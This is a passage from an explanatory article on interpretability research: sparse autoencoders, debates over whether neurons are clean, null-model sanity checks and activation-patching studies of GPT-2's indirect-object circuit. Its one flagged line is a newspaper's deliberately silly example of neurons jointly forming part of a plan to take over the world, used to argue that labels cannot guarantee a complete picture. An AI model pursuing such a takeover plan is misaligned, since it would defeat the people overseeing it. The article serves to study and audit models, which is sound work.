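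The items also depend on how many the researcher asks for. In a language model with 512 neurons, a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be informative, since few people would have thought to look for the third kind, but it doesn't settle whether the network has one base64 feature or three.

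Absorption is a worse fault because it makes a sensible description wrong in particular cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found items that seem to mean "starts with S" but are inactive on certain words, such as "short". The penalty causes this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate items incur a penalty of 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41, so it incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. The item for "short" therefore absorbs the first letter, and the general item need not be active on that word. A researcher who used the general item to find every word starting with S would miss "short" without any warning.

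The items an SAE finds also depend partly on the random seed, which fixes its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with the same settings and changed only the seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 items for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the items were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest items and set the rest to zero, were state of the art at the time, but they depended on the seed more than SAEs with the penalty above.

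The end-to-end study reports that its training was robust to the seed, which doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's result. That study compared training runs with two seeds, and runs can have similar overall scores even when their dictionaries differ. Paulo and Belrose compared the dictionary items, which are what a researcher goes on to describe. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that people should stop expecting a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model.

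Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the instability look less damaging. For each item, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable items carried most of what the SAE needed to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But they were not simply noise, because together they covered regions of activation space, called subspaces, that recurred from seed to seed. Each SAE divided these regions differently.

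Two SAEs could agree on the plane a circle lies in without having a single item in common. If points are spread evenly around the circle, a dictionary of eight items that point at it from the centre, 45° apart, reconstructs the points just as well after all eight are turned by 10°. Real networks contain many such shapes. The network that added numbers modulo 113 had five circles, and Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects more examples, including loops for the days of the week and the months of the year, smooth curves for historical years, and surfaces for colours. For shapes like these, the subspace is a better part than any of the items an SAE divides it into.

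So a researcher has reason to trust the common, stable items more than the 30% figure suggests. This helps little when searching for a rare behaviour, because an item active once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to an average.

### Are the neurons clean after all?

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and later started OpenAI's project to have a language model describe neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence for superposition.

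He began with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the pictures that activate it most, searching for a single thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, V-shaped flames activate it too, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Those extra cases are the best argument for the new reading, because "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to flames and pool tables that "cats and cars" does not.

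The new description may still be incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V drawn on paper, it is responding to something besides the V shape. A stricter test would be to replace the neuron with a handmade V detector, as Olah's group did with the curve detectors.

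Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. As a second piece of evidence, *Zoom In* had traced the output of a clean car detector to many neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs, and had taken this as a sign that the network was representing cars wherever there was room. If those neurons detect poses, a car detector is a reasonable input for them.

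His main idea about language models is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then comes to respond to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. In a frontier model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses written in base64 and to some Bengali. He expected this to be an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained "pr" words. On this view, a neuron groups similar things, whereas superposition would group unrelated things that seldom occur at the same time.

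Extracts from the essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, list other reasons why a neuron might seem polysemantic, including poor tools, poor explanations and a network that learned badly. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* adds that Cammarata blames the architecture of early networks, which hampered learning in their deeper layers, and evaluations in which a plausible explanation could pass for a correct one. He also thinks that people look for the wrong kind of meaning. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them "more as control flow", the instructions that determine which part of a program runs next.

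### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that drew most attention come from preliminary audits of two language models, GPT-2 XL and the much newer Qwen3-32B.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counted as a success | A written description predicts the activations well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
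| Share that succeeded | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

About 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Mowshowitz, who admires the work, warns that nobody has measured a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The last column is about a different model, and the first two measure different things about the same network. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. For 1.7% of neurons, the description scored above 0.7, which means that it explained about half of the variation in the activations. A neuron could fail this test because GPT-4 described it badly. In 2026 the question was whether a neuron has one main meaning, which it can have even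 if much of its activity remains unexplained. Some of the 70% might therefore fail the 2023 test even with an excellent description.

Sample size is a smaller worry, because with 500 neurons drawn at random, chance would move a figure of 70% by only about four percentage points in either direction.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes it easier to reach a high percentage rated clean. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. A neuron that was positive for recipes and negative for tax law would respond to two unrelated topics, but the audit would count it as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, and a neuron's two poles are clean or not independently of each other, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

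### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the work on modular addition, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata advises treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron "with a few grouped meanings", because the network treats them as similar. Much of the disagreement is thus about when to count several meanings as one. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several AI agents describe a neuron together, instead sorts whatever activates a neuron into clusters by meaning and explains each cluster separately. It counts a neuron active for causation and for certain uses of prepositions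 as having two targets.

A looser standard also makes it easier to find a common thread where there is none. Hyperdimensional illustrates the essay with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and a few other things. They seem unrelated until one learns that Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to show how a strange list can have a simple explanation. But given enough freedom in choosing a description, a clever person or a language model can find something that nearly any seven items have in common. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". That may be true, but it lets a believer blame every failure to explain a neuron on the observer. The claim becomes testable only if someone fixes the description first and then checks it against new inputs, including ones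 that fit the description and so should activate the neuron.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. He told Hindustan Times that it is possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper's deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata answers a version of this objection in the essay. He expects the work to get easier as it goes on, as in a crossword, because each neuron's description has to fit those of the neurons connected to it. For the same reason, he would rather map a whole network than search it for a vague concept such as deception. He calls the most ambitious form of this argument highly speculative.

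Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic event, while many interpretability researchers thought it was merely good. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. He has promised a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Other researchers will need its methods and thresholds to repeat the audits.

Other work suggests that he is at least partly right about arbitrariness. *Signal in the Noise* looks at features that seem unrelated but interfere with each other inside a network. It uses patterns of interference shared by two small models to design interventions, and finds that these shift the behaviour of much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in predictable ways. If each network packed its features wherever there happened to be room, we would not expect the patterns to carry over. The result shows that something other than chance brings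 the overlapping features together, but not that they have a meaning in common.

Even if Cammarata is completely right, neurons would describe only part of a transformer, because the residual stream has none. No function acts on the stream's numbers one at a time, so, setting aside the rescaling step, someone could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different numbers. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, and researchers must find directions or subspaces there in some other way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes feed-forward layers as already fairly tractable. For the residual stream he would use a tool that finds subspaces, and for attention he would use parameter decomposition. His colleague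 Lee Sharkey explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights, whereas an SAE splits up its activations. The hope is to find the pieces of the computation directly.

### Training a network to be easier to read

Researchers could also avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons are good parts for describing them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the research behind the small algorithm for closing quotation marks. In their sparsest models, they forced all but about one in a thousand weights to be zero.

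This discourages superposition because reading a feature spread over hundreds of neurons takes hundreds of connections, and a sparse network has too few for that. It performs better if it keeps each feature in a few neurons. For a set of simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of each network as they could while it still performed well. The circuits that remained in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting text.

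Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the weights sparser simplified the circuits but made the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the billions in a chatbot.

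Companies are unlikely to pay that much for their main products, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. A researcher can then change something understandable in the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. The early results were encouraging, but a bridge is a learned translation, much like an SAE. If the ordinary model responds as expected, the two models respond alike to that change, but they may still compute their answers differently.

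## How can a tool report meaning in a network that has learned nothing?

Cammarata's audits of neurons and the catalogues of sparse autoencoder (SAE) items rest on the same kind of evidence. Someone, usually a language model, writes a description that fits the texts that activate a part of the network. To find out how much a good fit shows, researchers can run the tool on a null model, a comparison case where the claimed finding cannot exist, such as a copy of the network with random weights. If the tool reports as much meaning in the null model as in the trained network, its results for the trained network are no evidence that training produced the meaning, though they could still be correct.

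### A hundred findings by luck

The best-known null model in neuroscience is a dead salmon that Bennett and colleagues put in an MRI scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and applied the usual statistics, and activity in parts of its brain seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that some complete interpretability analyses likewise produce an explanation even when the system contains no relevant mechanism.

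The fish result came from running many tests without allowing for chance. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 features for a link with sarcasm and accepts any link that would arise by chance only 1% of the time. If none of the features has anything to do with sarcasm, about 100 will pass anyway. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 1% to 0.0001% for each feature. The risk of even one false finding is then at most 1%.

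*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive. They found several at the 5% threshold, but did not expect them to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. However, a probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, also had some success predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not seen. This result was probably not luck, so correcting for chance would not remove it. A random network's activations still contain some information about the input words, and a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative sentence.

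### Random weights and random labels

AI researchers were using null models before anyone compared their field to the salmon study. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. A map that explains how a network recognises a dog should look different once the network can no longer recognise one. Yet some of the maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

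A probe is also trained, so its success may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network did. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed leaving the network alone and randomising the labels. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps throughout, so "cat" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 2. These labels are made up after the network is trained, so the network can't have learned them, and a probe that gets them right has memorised words. If a probe scores 95% on nouns and verbs but 90% on the made-up labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

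*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) varied the texts given to a trained network rather than randomizing its weights. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Any collection of text has ten sentences that activate a given neuron most, even if none of them activates it much. Ten lines from song lyrics will also have something in common because they are all song lyrics. Looking at the top examples from a single source can therefore create the illusion of a clear meaning even when the network has been trained.

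### How a language model grades a description

Language models now do most of this looking, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of items. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with the work that produced the figure of 1.7% for GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text, record the activations of one neuron or item, and collect passages that activate it strongly.
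2. Show these passages to a language model, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model that can't see the activations, have it predict them, and score the description by how well the predictions match.

In the original version, the language model predicts a number for every token, and the score depends on the correlation between predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of computation, so later researchers mostly ask for a yes or no. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per item. Two are among those that activate the item most, two come from a draw that favours strong activation, and ten are random. The language model predicts which passages activate the item, and the score is the share it gets right.

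These scores are easy to misread because a score of 0.8 means different things in tests with different proportions of activating passages. In this test, a judge that always answered "none of them" would be right about the ten random passages (unless one happened to activate the item) and would score 0.71. The same judge would score 0.5 in a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

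The scores also don't measure what the network does with an activation. If an item is active whenever the word "trainers" appears, a description of that pattern gets a high score whether or not the network uses the item.

### Similar scores for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied SAEs to models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's initial weights, from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was made the same way as the second but kept the trained embeddings.

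They also needed a case where the method should fail, so they gave every token in the trained model a new random embedding each time it occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 items from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the item. In the largest model tested, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the case designed to fail stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that such scores separate trained from random transformers with one layer. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the scores were least informative for the largest models, which are most like the ones people want to understand.

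For one item from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the three strongest examples all contain the word "trainers", but they refer to tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The item's description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others" and also mentions units of measurement and acronyms. Another item, from a version with redrawn weights, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Both items responded to a string of letters, and the language model supplied most of the meaning.

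A tool can report meaning in a network with random weights because those weights stay the same from one word to the next. The word "trainers" always starts from the same embedding, even if that embedding is random, and the residual stream carries it forward from layer to layer. When the researchers broke the link between words and embeddings, the scores collapsed.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the activations of a random network suit an SAE so well. One is that language is already a mixture of many features, few of which are present at once, and that a random network preserves this structure. For example, the triangle of features A, B and C is stored in two activations at (1, 0), (−0.50, 0.87) and (−0.50, −0.87). If a layer with arbitrary weights turns every pair of activations (*p*, *q*) into (2*p* + *q*, *q*), the three directions become (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87,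 −0.87). Each feature still has its own direction, and the features occur together as rarely as before, so an SAE can still be used to look for them.

The other hypothesis is that random networks add structure of this kind. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, an SAE reconstructed the result with fewer active items than for the original vectors. The same happened with random noise, which has no features to preserve. They found some support for both hypotheses but did not settle which matters more in a transformer.

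On either hypothesis, the SAE is working correctly. Heap and colleagues point out that keeping words apart is a simple computation, and that the SAE may be describing it accurately. A high average score therefore does not show that the network has learned anything.

They also found that the trained and random models differ in how widely each item's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers. In the random models, items responded to one token or a few, and those that responded to more tended to get worse descriptions. Only the trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Such items are much better candidates for something learned, but they don't show up in an average over 100 items.

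### Tests that a trained model passes

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with a wider range of tests. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B, once with its final weights and once with its starting weights, and the trained model did better on most of the tests.

| Test | Which model's SAEs did better? |
|---|---|
| Predict a labelled concept, such as a profession, from a few items | Trained, by a wide margin |
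| Remove an unwanted clue, such as gender, from a classifier for professions | Trained, by a wide margin |
| Preserve the model's own output | Trained, by a wide margin |
| Automated explanation score | Trained, slightly |
| Damage the classifier for one concept without damaging others | Untrained |

The last row is probably an artefact. That test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses, and classifiers for the untrained model started with less. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed all these tests to compare SAEs for the same model, so the other rows need some caution too.

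The results in the table conflict less with Heap's than they appear to, because the explanation score again separated the two models poorly. Two of the three tests that separated them well start from concepts that people had already labelled. This makes those two less likely to give misleading results, but they can't check an item for a concept that nobody thought to label, and researchers use SAEs largely to find such concepts.

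The untrained model is also a useful baseline for probes. A probe that read the activations directly, without an SAE, was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the untrained one. Training therefore raised accuracy by only 10 percentage points. Comparing 94% with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate that gain as 44 points.

Board games are a cleaner case, because a move does not name a concept the way a word does. According to Heap and colleagues, an earlier study led by Karvonen found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the whole position, so an SAE can't identify one just by detecting a recurring token.

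### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Before that, they tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of SAE, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 items and a target of 20 active items per example.

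When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one example in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

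The features the three designs recovered were nearly all common ones, which partly explains how they could reconstruct the examples so well while recovering so few. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. But frequency can't explain the failure when all features were equally common. In that case, the designs must have found other directions that rebuild the examples fairly well but didn't generate them.

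The artificial data may be a harder test than real activations. It packs 20 active features into 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model used 160 active items in 2,304 dimensions. Yet TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equally common features could be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a separate benchmark with more structured data. TopK again recovered features best, while the others reconstructed the data well but recovered features poorly.

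For real activations, nobody has the list of true features, so the researchers built SAEs that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. They tried three restrictions, on either the encoder (the step that computes each item's strength) or the decoder (the items' directions):

- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the encoder learns, and each direction may turn by up to about 37° from its random starting point.
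- Frozen Encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate an item are random and never change, but the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 160 active items:

| | Variation explained | Explanation score | Probing with one item | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
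| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 or 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of items above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper gives both figures for the Soft-Frozen explanation score. The probing test measures how well the single best item predicts a labelled concept. In the editing test, researchers change some of the items for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

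No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matched fully trained SAEs on every measure. They write that their baselines match, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but these figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse at probing. Across three layers of two models, with three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

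The close match in explanation scores is also less surprising given that the score depends on when an item is active. The encoder determines this, and the Soft-Frozen version has a fully trained encoder. The Frozen Encoder is the proper null model for this score. It did much worse, though nearly a third of its items still scored above 0.7.

The Soft-Frozen directions are also less random than the name implies, because each item can turn up to 37° from its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within 37° of any starting direction is practically zero, so no item can line up with it closely. But an item that starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37° towards it reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 means identical directions, 0 a right angle), while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.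 Their best answer to this objection is a stricter version that allowed a turn of only 18°. It explained less of the variation (0.69) but still scored 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for probing.

The tests themselves leave little room for a trained SAE to stand out. Karvonen and colleagues scored about 0.65 in the same kind of probing test on the same layer using the residual stream's values directly, without an SAE. Compared with that baseline, the Soft-Frozen and Frozen Encoder versions gained practically nothing, and full training gained about 0.07.

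Editing scores have a similar floor, because an edit that did nothing would leave every other fact intact and score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variation and probed at chance, but still scored 0.49 for editing. The fully trained SAEs for that model scored only 0.53, so the near tie between frozen and trained SAEs there is almost no evidence about whether the trained SAEs' features are real.

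Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower claim. Training helps, but by far less than a reader would infer from a score of 0.90 without seeing the baseline. The researchers advise anyone who proposes a new design to train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

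### Choosing what to randomise

What a null model can show depends on what it removes and what it keeps. Randomising all the weights tests whether a finding depends on training at all. If the finding disappears in that network but survives in a random network with trained embeddings, it probably comes from the embeddings and not from the later layers. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and a half-trained version of the network can show when in training the finding appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends all of these comparisons, along with shuffled labels, and notes that researchers can build them more easily for neural networks than in most empirical sciences.

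One random network is not enough, since it may be unusual. If a trained network scores higher than 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This comparison takes little compute for a probe, but an SAE has to be trained afresh on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours for each of theirs, so 20 would take ten days on one graphics processor.

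Some researchers would rather improve the tools than add statistics to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one tool at a time. It also calls comparison with random networks a weak test. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a tool can pass by detecting any of these differences and still be wrong about how the trained network works.

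## What does changing a network's internal signals prove?

A random network's activations contain information about the input that the network never learned to use, and the same can be true of a trained network. Suppose a language model computes a number that is 1 when the text so far is in French and −1 when it is in English, but every weight leading out of that number is zero. A probe trained on the number would identify the language every time, but removing the number wouldn't change the text the model writes. Between 2016 and 2019, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length, but a probe can't show whether the network uses any of it.

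Researchers change an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but the result can be misleading because the change may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

### Patching one run into another

The most studied example in language models is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

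Activation patching compares two runs of the network. The clean run uses the sentence above. The corrupted run uses a similar sentence with a different answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The researcher records an activation in the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with that activation in place of its own and lets the later layers compute as usual. The result is

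recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the corrupted run with the patch. The recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. The patch restores three quarters of the preference for Mary, so the activation carries information that distinguishes the two sentences, and later layers respond to it. The test can't detect information the sentences share, such as that a name should come next.

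The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose two attention heads carry the same message and either is enough. Patching the clean activation of either head into the corrupted run gives a recovery of 1, so each head looks sufficient and the two recoveries add up to 2. Patching a corrupted activation into either head in the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still carries the clean message, and this makes each head look irrelevant.

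### Twenty-six attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to work out how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. The model has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

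They started at the output and worked backwards with a more selective version of patching, called path patching. It changes what a head contributes to chosen later parts and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that there was no right answer. First they looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The main ones work like this:

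1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on where it was.
2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up this signal and steer the next group of heads away from John.
3. Three name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

For each class of heads, Wang and colleagues checked the description as well as the effect. If a name mover copies names, it should do so for any name, so they computed what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

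They also found that the message in step 1 is mostly about a position, not a name. When they patched in signals that pointed to the wrong position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in signals from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Two more attention heads push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong. They did not try to explain the feed-forward layers. The model could still do the task when any one of these layers except the first was removed, but not when all the layers after the first were removed together. The circuit therefore explains only how the attention heads do the task while the feed-forward layers run as usual.

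### Backup heads and three tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing the heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero would have been simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output. Averaging removes what varies between sentences, such as which name occurs twice, and keeps what stays the same, such as the need for a name.

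When they removed all three name movers in this way, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun copying Mary's name to the output. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, but the others did not, including one that mostly copied the subject of a clause. A possible cause of the backup behavior is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

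Someone who had removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and looked only at the output would have concluded that they hardly matter. Someone could also make the opposite mistake, because a head that only works after other heads are removed can look like part of the normal mechanism. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that larger language models also have backup behaviour that hides the effect of an intervention.

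Wang and colleagues therefore put the circuit through three tests:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone and the full model | Logit difference of 3.10 against 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | The circuit and the full model after the removal of the same heads from both | Close for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but up to 3.09 apart for sets chosen to maximise the gap |
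| Minimality | The circuit with and without one head, after the removal of other heads chosen to expose its effect | Every head made a difference of at least 1% of 3.56 |

Completeness is meant to detect backup circuits. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. But if she removes that circuit from both her explanation and the model, nothing remains of her explanation, while the model still does the task.

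The circuit failed the hardest version of this test. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so for some sets of heads the explanation barely helped predict what the model would do without them. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

Judging circuits by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with no backup heads or negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they proposed. They still preferred the larger circuit because it was easier to show that the simpler one was incomplete.

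Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They put an extra sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model rated John as more likely than Mary in 23% of these cases, but in only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence because the sentences played no part in finding the circuit, though they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

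### Swapping what should be interchangeable

Removing heads tests which ones belong in a circuit, but not the description of what each one computes. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to test both at once. The method relies on the fact that any description of a mechanism implies that some activations are interchangeable.

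In the two-neuron network described earlier, P passes on *a* and Q adds any excess of *b* over *a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, Q's activation is 2 and the output is 3. If Q encodes the value of *b*, replacing its activation with one from any other input where *b* = 3 should leave the output unchanged. But with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, Q's activation is 3, and swapping it in changes the output to 4, which contradicts the hypothesis. If Q instead encodes how far *b* exceeds *a*, the replacement can come from *a* = 4 and *b* = 6. Q's activation for that input is also 2, so the output stays at 3, as this hypothesis predicts.

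Causal scrubbing makes such swaps at random for every part of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis treats a part of the network as irrelevant, that part's activation can come from any input. The researcher then measures how much the loss has risen. Suppose the loss is 1 for the intact network, 5 when every activation comes from a random input, and 2 after the swaps that the hypothesis allows. The hypothesis has recovered 3 of the 4 points between the random and intact losses, or 75%.

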